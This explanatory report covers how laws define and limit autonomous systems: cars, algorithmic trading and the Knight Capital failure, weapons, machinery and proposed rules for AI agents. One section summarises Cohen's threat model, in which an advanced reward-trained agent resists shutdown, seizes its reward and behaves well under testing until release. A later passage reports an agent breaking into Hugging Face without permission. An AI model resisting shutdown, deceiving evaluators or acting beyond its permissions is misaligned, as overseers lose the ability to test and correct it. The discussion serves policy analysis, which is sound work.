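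Suppose a woman reads a newspaper while her car drives itself on an approved motorway, and the car breaks the speed limit. She is the "user-in-charge" because she is in the car and able to control it but isn't doing so. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, with some exceptions, she commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, though she remains liable as a driver in other respects. If the car signals her to take over and she ignores the signal until the time allowed runs out, she can lose this immunity.

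Responsibility for the driving passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* says every authorised vehicle will have one. Addleshaw Goddard's *Why is the AV Act important?* distinguishes cars with a user-in-charge from driverless vehicles that have none. Driverless vehicles need a licensed operator to oversee them, and it is an offence to use a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight.

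No vehicle can receive authorisation until the government's safety principles take effect. The UK government opened a consultation on a draft in June (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the draft has ten principles and aims for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, and that the consultation closed on 9 September. CMS expects the whole Act to be in operation in the second half of 2027. Until then, the government is gathering evidence through a pilot scheme launched in May 2026, according to Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles*.

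Both the UN rules and the British test are weak at the boundary with driver assistance. A company can design a car that does nearly all the driving but require constant supervision, which keeps the car under separate rules for assisted driving. The driver then remains responsible, even if the car performs so well for months that the driver stops paying attention. The trigger tracks the role the manufacturer assigns to the driver, who may supervise much less in practice.

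### Algorithmic trading

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has regulated algorithmic trading since January 2018. It defines this as trading in which an algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price or in what quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". The definition covers even a simple program that splits a large order into hourly portions and chooses their timing, but not one that only forwards orders to an exchange without setting any parameters.

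Article 17 of MiFID II requires an investment firm that trades this way to notify its regulator and the exchange, test and monitor its systems, and prevent erroneous orders. A technical standard, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, specifies the controls:

- Before an order goes out, automatic checks block it if its price, value or volume is outside set limits, or if the firm is sending too many messages.
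- After a set number of repeated executions, the system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on.
- While the system trades, staff monitor it in real time, and alerts must reach them within five seconds of the event.
- In an emergency, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every exchange to which it is connected. The standard calls this "kill functionality".

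A person designated by senior management must approve each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader are responsible for every order. It remains fully responsible when it buys the software from someone else.

One part of the law measures how fast a system acts. A firm may count as a high-frequency trader, which has extra duties, if its infrastructure is built for speed, its system decides on orders without a person, and it sends on average at least two messages per second for one financial instrument on an exchange, or four per second across all instruments there. Unlike training compute, the message rate measures what the system does in operation.

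### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

The American firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained what went wrong in an October 2013 order.

Knight was updating the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag, a software switch that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. When customers' orders arrived with the flag set, seven servers ran the new code and the eighth ran Power Peg.

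Power Peg originally counted how many shares it had traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the program without retesting Power Peg. Power Peg therefore kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares.

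Knight's staff had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the failure, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so the old function started running on those too. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it.

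The program couldn't learn, predict prices or plan. It needed no training compute, and a test for general abilities would have found none. It could do great damage because it had direct access to the market, worked faster than people could react and had no effective limit. No one used it to cause harm. Knight's failure is an especially clear case of agency-related risk without advanced capability, although Knight's procedures contributed as much as the code.

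The EU's later controls match these causes closely. A limit on repeated executions would probably have stopped the old function within moments, and a rule requiring a second person to check each installation might have exposed the missing update. A kill function alone would have helped less, because it cancels orders that are still waiting, and Knight's orders were being filled almost at once. Knight also needed to stop the program from sending new orders.

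Knight is weaker evidence that rules of this kind prevent failures. The United States already had a rule requiring automatic controls before orders reached the market, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million in the first enforcement case under it. The rule's autonomy trigger covered the right system, but the firm's controls were inadequate.

### Weapons

The US Department of Defense regulates autonomy in weapons through Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current edition dates from 25 January 2023, and the contract terms that OpenAI published in early 2026 for its work with the department still referred to it. The directive is internal policy, so the department can change it without Congress.

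A weapon system is autonomous under the directive if "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It is semi-autonomous if an operator chooses the target and the weapon then guides itself there, as many guided missiles do. The distinction depends on who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the weapon is. A weapon that selects targets by itself is still autonomous even if an operator can watch and override it.

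The directive requires all weapons it covers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase it leaves open to interpretation. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. A system must complete its engagements within limits, including time and area, that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or ask an operator for further input. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

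Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as supervised weapons that protect crewed ships from incoming missiles. The Phalanx gun on warships, an example of this older, narrow kind of autonomy, has an automatic mode in which its radar finds and tracks a missile and the gun fires within seconds, too fast for a sailor to approve each shot.

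Commanders and operators must use the weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war. Responsibility for these weapons is clearer than for many commercial systems because the military already has a chain of command. But the department writes, applies and can waive its own policy, so no outside authority decides whether a weapon is ready.

The directive also does not apply to some systems that act on their own: mines, which explode without human approval, and autonomous "cyberspace capabilities". A military software agent that broke into a computer network without supervision would not need the directive's senior review, although other military rules and the law of war would still apply.

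### Machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it carries out all its essential safety functions in the area where it travels and works "without permanent interaction of an operator". A driverless tractor or warehouse truck can meet this definition without using machine learning.

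Such a machine must work in an enclosed, protected zone, or have devices that detect people, animals and obstacles nearby, or both. Where relevant, it must also have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from it remotely. The supervisor can start the machine, stop it or bring it to a safe position, but doesn't drive it. The machine must not operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

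A separate rule covers control systems whose behaviour can change through learning and that can act with varying autonomy. They must not make the machine act outside "its defined task and movement space", which limits its action space directly. For example, if a warehouse robot learns that a route through the staff canteen, outside its defined space, is faster, the manufacturer must have made it impossible for the robot to go there. People must be able to correct the machine at all times so that it remains safe. The system must also record data about its safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year.

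The manufacturer assesses the risks, meets the safety requirements and declares that the machine complies. An outside body must also assess some machines with safety systems that learn. If another company later modifies a machine substantially, that company takes on the manufacturer's duties.

The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, contained in the Digital Omnibus on AI, move machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the Act's list of product safety laws. An AI system that is a safety component of a machine can still be high-risk, but the detailed duties for it will come through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add health and safety requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as human oversight, risk management and incident reporting. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028, more than a year after the Machinery Regulation itself starts to apply.

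During this period, the regulation sets more specific limits on what learning machines may do than the AI Act does. The new requirements will probably improve documentation and monitoring, but their effect on autonomy will depend on how the Commission writes them.

### The shared design

Officials wrote these rules for different machines and reached fairly similar solutions.

| Rule | What makes the machine autonomous | Limits on where or how it acts | Handover or stop | Who answers for it |
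|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN driving rules (expected January 2027) | Performs the whole driving task | Declared driving conditions | Request to a fallback user, or a safe state | Manufacturer |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act (full operation expected in late 2027) | Drives with nobody monitoring in order to intervene | Authorised locations and circumstances | Request to the user-in-charge, or operator oversight | Authorised self-driving entity; licensed operator if there is no user-in-charge |
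| EU trading rules (since 2018) | Sets order parameters with little or no human intervention | Limits on price, value, volume and messages | Automatic shut-off and kill function | Investment firm |
| US weapons directive (edition of 2023) | Selects and engages targets without further operator input | Time, area and other limits set by commanders | Ends the engagement or asks the operator | Approving officials, commanders and operators |
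| EU Machinery Regulation (from January 2027) | Travels and works without permanent operator interaction | Enclosed zone or detection devices; a defined task and space for learning machines | Remote stop or safe position | Manufacturer |

Together, the rules provide for a handover of control, a bounded environment, a way to stop the system and a named responsible party, but their emphasis differs. Trading happens too fast for an ordinary handover, so the trading rules rely more on automatic limits and let a person restart the system later. The mobile machinery rules focus on keeping people and machines apart.

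Each of these definitions covers one task that a person used to do, such as watching the road or choosing a target, and applies when a machine does that task alone, so none is a general measure of autonomy. EU drone law is stricter, because a flight is autonomous only if the remote pilot is unable to intervene. A drone that flies itself while a pilot watches with a working override is not autonomous under that law, but a self-driving car may be autonomous under the UN rules even if its occupant can take over. "Autonomous system" would therefore need a more specific definition before it could serve as one trigger for all sectors.

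The need to specify limits in advance also creates difficulties for systems with more flexible software. Japan has asked the UN experts to examine "end-to-end" driving systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perceiving the road to making decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan noted in its paper that such systems can respond more flexibly but that investigators may be unable to reproduce an error or find its cause after an accident. Regulators can still limit which roads these cars may use, but it is harder to prove that the cars will behave safely within those limits.

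### Why the design needs a defined activity

These rules work best where the state already controls an activity or product. An authority can refuse to approve a car or withdraw an investment firm's licence. It knows whom to inspect, and standards usually exist for humans doing the same job. A test that compares a car with a competent driver makes sense because countries have long experience of licensing drivers and investigating crashes.

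A defined activity also makes it easier to define a safe stop. A car can pull over, a trading firm can cancel its waiting orders and a digger can stop moving. None of these is perfectly safe. A car that stops in a tunnel can cause a crash, for example, but engineers can study the likely situations beforehand.

Control over access also helps sectoral regulators. The EU's small-series scheme for driverless vehicles, introduced in 2022, limited its exemptions to vehicle types with no more than 1,500 registrations a year, according to a later EU amending act. Such a cap limits how much harm one design fault can do while regulators gather experience. It works because cars must be registered, unlike copies of a software agent.

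Shared supply chains make responsibility harder to assign even within a sector. In October 2026, in a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain and its vehicle approval agency examined whether the UN rules could allow separate approval of a driving system that a supplier sells to several car manufacturers. They wrote that separate approval could avoid repeated assessments but could also leave legal responsibility unclear or let a supplier withhold information. They suggested testing the system in vehicles and sharing safety management duties.

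### A software agent without a sector

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, contrast machines such as self-driving cars, which regulators test and certify for a particular activity, with agentic AI, a general-purpose technology that companies adapt to many uses. The user of an agent sets the goal, and the agent chooses the means, which may include tools or other agents that the user didn't expect. Reed and colleagues warn that the certification rules for physical machines are too specific to each activity to support general conclusions.

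Suppose a small company gives an agent a browser, an e-mail account and a payment card and asks it to organise a trade fair. The agent might hire a caterer, negotiate with a landlord, post advertisements and accept the terms of a dozen websites. Each task has some law attached to it, such as contract or data protection law, but no authority licenses the activity of "organising things on the internet". The four shared elements are all harder to apply:

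- The company can restrict the agent to a list of websites, but no regulator has defined a suitable environment for it, and a very short list would make it much less useful.
- Stopping the agent doesn't recall an e-mail or cancel a signed contract.
- A handover works only if someone understands what the agent has done so far, perhaps across hundreds of steps.
- The company may be responsible under ordinary law, while the model's developer and the maker of the scaffold know more about why it failed.

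Reed and colleagues examine the last problem in detail. Regulation usually assumes that a firm can foresee and control the risks of its activity. When a firm buys an agent, the supplier may keep information about risks confidential or be unaware of them, and some risks arise only when several companies' components are combined. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm as the main responsible party but also give suppliers duties according to their knowledge and control. The trading rules already make the firm fully responsible, but a firm may not be able to test a general agent from an outside supplier as thoroughly as a narrow trading program.

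A general-purpose agent can come under a sector's rules when it is used in that sector. If an investment firm lets an agent built on a language model decide the timing and price of its share orders, Article 17 applies just as it would to a simpler program, because the trigger doesn't depend on the type of model. The price limits and kill function remain useful even if nobody can explain the agent's reasoning.

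But sector rules may not apply to everyone who uses the agent. A private investor who lets the same agent trade through an ordinary retail account isn't an investment firm, so Article 17 doesn't require that investor to test it or install a kill function. The broker still has duties concerning its own systems. The exemption may be reasonable for one investor with modest savings, because a mistake mostly hurts that person. It is less reassuring if 100,000 customers use the same agent and it sells the same shares for all of them on the same afternoon.

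The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that testing bodies use to describe which high-risk systems they are competent to assess. The code helps an authority find a suitable tester once a system needs assessment for another reason, so it doesn't bring the trade fair agent within the high-risk rules.

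## Proposals to make autonomy or agency the trigger

Since much of the trade fair agent's work falls outside sector rules, several researchers would make autonomy or agency the condition for extra duties under general law. The AI Act may appear to do this already, because Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy".

Recital 12 explains the phrase as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition require very little independence. They exclude systems designed to work solely with full manual human involvement, but a system that needs a person to type in its data still counts if it produces the output by itself. Almost every system therefore meets the condition, including the hotel chain's ranking program and an agent that runs servers overnight, so the condition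 can't separate agents from other software. A higher level of autonomy triggers no extra duty, although autonomy can influence a designation under Annex XIII. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, add that the definition conflates automation with autonomy.

### A ban on capable long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt and three colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, make the strictest proposal in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024). It would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and would tightly control the resources needed to build them. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy organisation, lead author Michael Cohen defined such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to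 serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

The main examples are systems trained by reward to pursue distant goals. Cohen argues that a very advanced system of this kind would be extremely good at maximising its reward, and that maximising reward means removing anything that could interrupt it, including people who might withhold the reward or switch the system off. The system would therefore have an incentive to take control of its own reward if it could, and to keep people from interfering.

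Cohen says this conclusion assumes that the system forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, acts rationally under uncertainty, can experiment with its own inputs without losing much, and is open to the possibility that tampering with its reward signal would count as success. He accepts that the last assumption is much less plausible for humans, many of whom would refuse to enter a machine that supplied only pleasant experiences, and he can't say what in human development makes the difference. Anyone who expects training by reward to produce motives closer to the mixed ones humans have can reject this assumption, and with it the conclusion.

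Cohen wants a ban rather than a testing duty because a test might not reveal the danger. An agent that recognises a test has an incentive to behave well until it is released. Researchers could trick less advanced agents with simulated environments for years and publish hundreds of papers showing that the method works. A more advanced agent could then see through it. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, calls such agents "AI systems that cannot be safely tested".

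The trigger would cover systems that are designed for long-term planning and capable enough to escape human control. To judge capability, Cohen would list the abilities that indicate danger and estimate the computing resources and training methods that could produce them. The ban would not cover systems below that estimate. He calls a FLOP count "rough" and "crude", and has suggested that the safe limit might be 10 to a power anywhere from the twenties to the thirties. He would also exempt systems that only imitate human behaviour, however capable, because he doesn't expect them to attempt radically superhuman things.

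Both conditions are hard to apply to current products. Cohen and his co-authors don't say how long a "long" horizon is, so it is unclear whether a programming agent trained by reward on tasks of a few hours would qualify. In 2024 Cohen described chatbots as technically reward-trained but not very strong at it, because their ability came from imitating human text. Developers have since put much more effort into training by reward, as DeepSeek did with R1, so the exemption for imitators probably covers fewer leading models than it did then. Cohen accepts that the ban would catch some harmless systems, and would narrow it only as researchers learn to tell harmless systems from dangerous ones.

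### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that the greatest danger lies in systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at once. He proposes duties that become stricter as a system combines more of these properties. Developers of systems with all three would face strict liability, meaning that an injured person would not have to prove fault.

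Aguirre adds compute caps of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a system. The second cap equals the combined speed of 100,000 processors that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second. A computer running at that speed would reach the training cap in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

The cap on running compute addresses a weakness of existing laws, which count the compute used to train a model but not the compute it uses when it reasons at length. But unless the rule added the compute of cooperating copies together, an operator could stay below the cap by splitting a task among ten copies of an agent. Deciding which copies to count together would be hard if different companies ran them.

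Requiring all three properties deliberately keeps the top class small, but someone still has to decide how much autonomy counts as "high". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at 3 for both autonomy and generality. A rule with a cut-off of 3 would count that model as high on both, while a cut-off of 4 would count it as high on neither. The compute caps need no such judgement, so in practice they would probably be the firmer part of the rule.

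### Counting actions

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, shares Cohen and colleagues' concern about human extinction but points out that their only specific criterion is training compute. He argues that this criterion fits poorly with agents that gain much of their ability by reasoning while they run. He doesn't think run-time compute is a good replacement either, because an agent can reuse stored results from one run in another, which makes it unclear where a run ends. An agent that keeps learning also blurs the line between training and use.

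He proposes limiting how many actions an agent can take in a row without human intervention. For example, if there is strong evidence that all sequences of up to 50 actions carry very low risk, the agent may take 51 before a person has to step in. Once sequences of 51 have an equally good record, the limit can rise again. The method relies on the similarity between sequences, since adding one action to a very safe sequence is unlikely to make it much more dangerous.

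Osogami prefers actions to their effects because nobody can list every state of the world that might precede a catastrophe, while developers decide which actions an agent can take and the agent can record them. A developer or deployer would submit three things to an authority:

- the action space within which the agent may act by itself
- the longest permitted sequence of autonomous actions, and how the developer counts them
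- evidence that shorter sequences are safe

The authority would then decide whether the agent could be deployed. The proposal expresses autonomy as a number that an official can compare with a limit, and does so more directly than the other proposals.

However, the count depends on how an action is defined. An agent that writes a script of 500 commands and runs it could be counted as taking one action or 500. Osogami suggests counting only actions with real effects outside the system, such as calls to other software or contact with people, and ignoring steps of internal reasoning. Developers would propose the measure themselves, so they could choose a flattering one. Osogami replies that they would at least have to work out everything the agent may do, and that an agent whose possible actions are too open-ended to check is "not yet fit for deployment". Applied strictly, this standard would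 rule out many programming agents, since a command line lets an agent do almost anything the computer can.

The safety evidence would also be incomplete. An agent with 20 possible actions can combine them into about 10 trillion (20^10) ten-step sequences, so testers could try only a tiny sample. The actions of several agents working together form a branching graph instead of a single sequence, and Osogami has no solution for agents that happen to collaborate without central control. His rule also assumes that developers have already excluded actions that are dangerous by themselves. It would do little about an agent that deletes a company's only database in its first step, though that harm is smaller than the ones he has in mind. He expects the rule to slow the growth of autonomy and says this is its purpose.

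### Reading agency inside the model

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would measure agency inside the language model that runs the agent. They object that most tests of agents record how many tasks an agent completes, which mixes agency with intelligence. They divide agency into three parts:

- preference rigidity, or how consistently the system keeps its preferences across tasks
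- independent operation, or how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification
- goal persistence, or how firmly it keeps pursuing a goal when its first approach fails

Their method adapts earlier work in which researchers found a chatbot's estimates of a user's age, gender and education in its internal calculations, and then changed them. A probe is a small program trained to recognise such a pattern in the numbers passing through the model. For each part of agency, one probe would measure the current level on a scale from −1 to 1, and a second would supply a direction in which to shift the numbers until the measurement reached a chosen target. Each part could be adjusted separately, so an agent in critical infrastructure, for example, could have low independence but high persistence.

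With such a scale, regulators could require tests before release, set limits for each industry and prohibit agents that score above a maximum. Insurers could charge more to cover agents with high scores. An agent might also find it harder to deceive a probe than an examiner who sees only its answers.

Nobody has shown that the three probes would work, and Boddy and Joseph say that their approach needs validation across different kinds of agents. Even reliable probes would measure the system's tendencies but not its permissions. An agent that gives up easily can still empty a bank account if it has the password. The control would also be hard to enforce for models that anyone can download, because users with the model's weights could turn the setting back up.

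### The layer that coordinates agents

In larger products, one agent often directs others. It assigns parts of the job to specialised agents, keeps a shared memory, checks the results and decides when to ask a person. Hacker and Holweg call this the orchestration layer and want oversight to shift towards it, because a coordinating agent can spread an error through everything it supervises.

They consider a new legal category, the "GPAI agent" (general-purpose AI agent). It would cover a "base agent" that many companies build into their products, the way they now use general-purpose models. One example is a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops around the world. Whoever assembled the agent would become its provider, with duties similar to those for general-purpose and systemic-risk models but adapted to the agent's tools, the limits on its autonomy and the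 knock-on effects of its actions.

The main argument for the category is efficiency, since one company could deal with the common risks before hundreds of customers have to. It would also fill a gap, because the coding agent isn't on the high-risk list, its underlying model may be below the compute thresholds, and the company that assembles it usually doesn't become a model provider.

Hacker and Holweg nevertheless conclude that reform isn't urgent. They argue that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, and that the rules for model providers already cover it. They add that new duties would burden small firms, and that cybersecurity and product liability law deal with part of the remaining risk. The first reason is weak for the cases that prompted the proposal, because the models in those cases are too small to have systemic-risk duties. Hacker and Holweg accept that the case for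 reform will strengthen if agents become more independent of any single model.

They prefer narrower changes. Users of high-risk agents would follow a schedule that sets how often people review the agent's work and what they must check and document. When a company turns a general agent into a high-risk system, the model's developer would have to give the company the information it needs to comply. These changes would improve supervision within the high-risk class but would not extend the class to the coding agent.

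### Scales of autonomy

Two autonomy scales described earlier could also supply a trigger. Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role. At the first level, the user is an operator who directs the work, then becomes a collaborator, a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, an approver who steps in only at certain points, and finally an observer. They propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its abilities and surroundings.

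Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine their autonomy rating with the other three into a profile meant to help regulators match oversight to the kind of agent. The profile gives regulators more information than a single level would, but it has no obvious point at which duties should begin.

A law could apply to systems at or above a chosen level of autonomy, much as driving rules distinguish Level 2 from Level 3. That works for cars because each level describes who does one task, but a general agent does many. An office agent might sort e-mail with its user as observer, pay invoices with the user as approver and draft contracts with the user as collaborator. A single level for the whole agent would have to be either the highest, which here comes from its most harmless task, or an average, which would hide the level at which it pays invoices. A separate level for each type of action would be more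 accurate, but this is already close to a list of permissions.

| Proposal | Condition | When an authority could check it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Designed for long-term planning, and capable enough to escape control | Before training, through estimates of resources | Ban on building; controls on resources |
| Aguirre | High autonomy, generality and intelligence; compute above a cap | Training compute beforehand; autonomy mostly in use | Stricter duties and liability; ban above the caps |
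| Osogami | Length of action sequences without human intervention | Before deployment and in use | Approval with a limit on length |
| Boddy and Joseph | Level of agency read from inside the model | After training | Tests, limits by industry, insurance, a ceiling |
| Hacker and Holweg (considered, not yet recommended) | A general agent that many companies build on | At release | Duties like those for model providers |
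| Feng and colleagues | Role left to the user | Before deployment | Certificate with a maximum level |

### What governments have done

Governments have mostly given advice on agents or applied existing rules to them. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, first published in January 2026, is voluntary. It advises organisations to choose suitable uses, limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and decide when a person must approve its actions. It applies to organisations that deploy agents, with no minimum level of autonomy, and autonomy is one factor in their risk assessments. A broad, imprecise scope does little harm in a framework without penalties, but would cause more trouble in a binding law.

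The European Commission is relying on its existing categories to cover AI agents, mainly as general-purpose AI systems. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*, reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, took this view in April while the AI Office was still assessing the new risks. The classification adds little by itself because, as Hacker and Holweg explain, the Act's extra duties for general-purpose technology apply to the providers of models, and general-purpose systems are subject to much the same duties as other systems.

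They also argued that a general-purpose agent isn't high-risk unless somebody gives it a specific high-risk use. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, by contrast, treat such an agent as high-risk if its provider fails to exclude those uses. Neither view depends on how independently the agent acts.

In the United States, the idea of a compulsory shutdown option returned after an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that lawmakers were proposing a "kill switch" that would let developers suspend or shut down their models in the face of severe risks. A shutdown duty is particularly well suited to systems that act, but its trigger doesn't have to be based on action. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers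 to be able to fully shut down any model that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 operations. That condition could have covered a chatbot without tools but would not have covered a small model running thousands of agents.

Contract law has a rule closer to an autonomy trigger. In July 2024, the UN's commission on trade law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. It covers contracts that automated systems form or carry out. According to Reed and colleagues, the user is responsible for the transactions unless the other party knew, or should have known, that the system was acting in an unintended way. Such a rule doesn't need a scale of autonomy because it only has to determine who is bound by the contract.

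Hacker and Holweg would go further and label agents with a "traffic light" to show people and other machines how much authority each agent has. An airline's chatbot could be labeled as authorized to sell tickets but not to grant discounts, so that a customer couldn't rely on a discount it invented. They would also reserve some acts for people, such as selling a company's core assets or making commitments above a set value (they give €1 million as an example).

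### Whether anyone can measure autonomy

All of these triggers share a problem, which is that customers can change an agent's autonomy after release. An assessor might certify an agent that asks before each payment, and a customer might then switch on automatic approval. Anthropic's figures on Claude Code show that experienced users often use automatic approval. A developer can't comply in advance with a limit that customers control, unless it removes the setting from the product.

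Human approval can also be a formality. Reed and colleagues warn that people assigned to judge an AI system's suggestions may come to "rubber-stamp" them. If an employee has to approve 2,000 actions in an eight-hour shift, each gets about 14 seconds. The records would show a person approving every step, and a scale based on the user's role would put the agent at a low level. A test of whether a human is in control is even easier to satisfy. Reed and colleagues separate goal autonomy, which only the user has, from solution autonomy, the agent's freedom to choose its means. A person set the goal of almost every agent, so an operator can truthfully name that person as the human in control.

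The review schedule that Hacker and Holweg propose would partly help, because an inspector can check how often a person looked and what they recorded. A law could also require reviewers to understand the output and have the power to change it, as California's rule on automated decisions does. Judging the quality of supervision in either way requires inspecting a particular workplace. Hacker and Holweg add that real-time supervision may become infeasible when an agent works quickly on many tasks at once, and they expect software will have to do some of the monitoring.

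Before training, there is even less to inspect, because the system has no users, tools or permissions and its developer may not know which products will contain it. A ban on building certain agents has to work at this stage, so Cohen relies on computing resources and training methods instead. The training method does give some evidence of agency, since a developer knows whether it plans to reward a model for completing long tasks. But most leading developers now do this to some extent, so this criterion would rarely distinguish between them.

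One reply is to measure an agent's permissions and tools, which are written down. Nannini and colleagues say the central choice in designing an agent is its "automation boundary", meaning which actions it carries out alone, which need a person's confirmation and which are irreversible. A shop's refund agent might look up orders and pay refunds of up to €50 by itself, ask for confirmation of larger refunds and have no access to the customer database. An inspector could compare these rules with the agent's access settings, and the law could apply to any agent able to do something costly or irreversible without confirmation. Nannini and colleagues also want each action authorised separately, with passwords and keys issued only when the agent needs them, which would leave a record of what it was allowed to do.

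Measuring an agent's skill with tools would not show how much oversight it needs. Lassiter and Bent describe a Tool Dexterity Index that gives an agent one point for the best use of a tool, subtracts one point for misuse and half a point for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that chose well seven times out of ten, overlooked a better tool twice and misused one once would score (7 − 1 − 1) / 10 = 0.5. A careful calendar assistant could easily score higher than a clumsy agent with access to the company's bank account, even though the clumsy agent needs more oversight.

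Permissions understate what an agent can do if it finds a way around them. Soares describes the Hugging Face break-in as an unexpected cyber operation, so presumably nobody had permitted it. A trigger based on permissions therefore works best for agents too weak to defeat their restrictions, and a legislator worried about the most capable systems needs something else as well.

Another reply is to measure task length. METR's time horizons do this in tests before release, while Osogami's count would apply to agents at work. The two measures can differ widely. In Anthropic's data, a typical stretch of uninterrupted work was far shorter than the longest ones. A limit based on what users do would affect only a few long sessions, but a limit based on what the model could do would cover every session, however short.

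The remaining option is to presume autonomy from capability. If tests show that a model can complete long tasks with realistic tools, the law would assume that somebody will let it do so unsupervised. A developer could try to rebut the presumption by showing that its product doesn't allow such use, just as providers can now contest the EU's compute presumption. The developer of a downloadable model would be very unlikely to succeed, because it can't control how others deploy the model. Having a person nominally approve the model's actions wouldn't help either, because the presumption is based on what the model can do.

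Such a presumption is unfair to careful operators if the duties fall on them, because a hospital that checks every action would be treated like a firm that checks none. The presumption is easier to defend for developers, whose duties would mainly be testing and reporting. The operator's duties could depend on the permissions it grants. Gardhouse and Oueslati observe that the AI Act currently requires only model providers to address certain risks, while providers of agents have general cybersecurity duties. If duties were divided this way, a company that lets an agent with modest capabilities delete records without confirmation would have duties even if the model's developer had none.

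## When in a model's life a trigger applies, and to whom

Dividing duties between a model's developer and the company that runs it as an agent works only if the law makes clear which company is which and when each one's duties begin. A trigger therefore sets who is responsible and from when, as well as what condition must be met. If a compute threshold applied only at release, a company could run a very large unreleased model on its own computers for a year without any duties under that threshold.

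### Placing a model on the EU market

The deciding moment in the AI Act is "placing on the market", the first time someone supplies a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a publisher that pays a laboratory to train a model and then offers it under its own brand is the provider. If a developer uploads a model to a public repository, the guidelines treat the developer as the provider, not the company hosting the repository.

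The provider can be a company that had no part in the training. Suppose an American developer sells a model only in the United States and clearly rules out its use in the EU, but a Dutch firm builds the model into a product anyway and sells the product there. Under the guidelines, the Dutch firm is then the model's provider and must document a model it didn't make. If the American developer had not ruled out use in the EU, it would be the provider.

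The provider of a systemic-risk model has to assess and reduce risks continuously from the start of pre-training onwards, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. A company that plans to sell a large model in Europe therefore has duties while the model is still in training.

A company that trains a model purely for research seems to have no duties under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, because the Act's definition of these models has a research exception. The guidelines don't explain how this exception fits with duties that start before release, so the company's duties may depend largely on what it intends to do with the model.

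The Commission's broad reading of "market" closes part of this gap, because it covers models used in internal processes that are essential to a product for others. If a company uses an unreleased model to run the customer service of a shop with European customers, the model is probably on the market. If the model only helps the company's researchers design the next model, it probably isn't. Many uses fall between these two, such as writing the code for a chatbot that the company sells in Europe, and the guidelines don't define "essential".

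### Internal use in California and New York

California's SB 53 applies earlier. Under its definitions, as published by CounselStack, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, even if it has not sold anything.

The duties then apply at different times. The transparency report is due before the developer releases or modifies a frontier model, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. Lending a model to an outside organisation mainly for testing doesn't count as release. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Incident reports are due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

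New York's amended RAISE Act has the same structure, but it does not apply until 1 January 2027.

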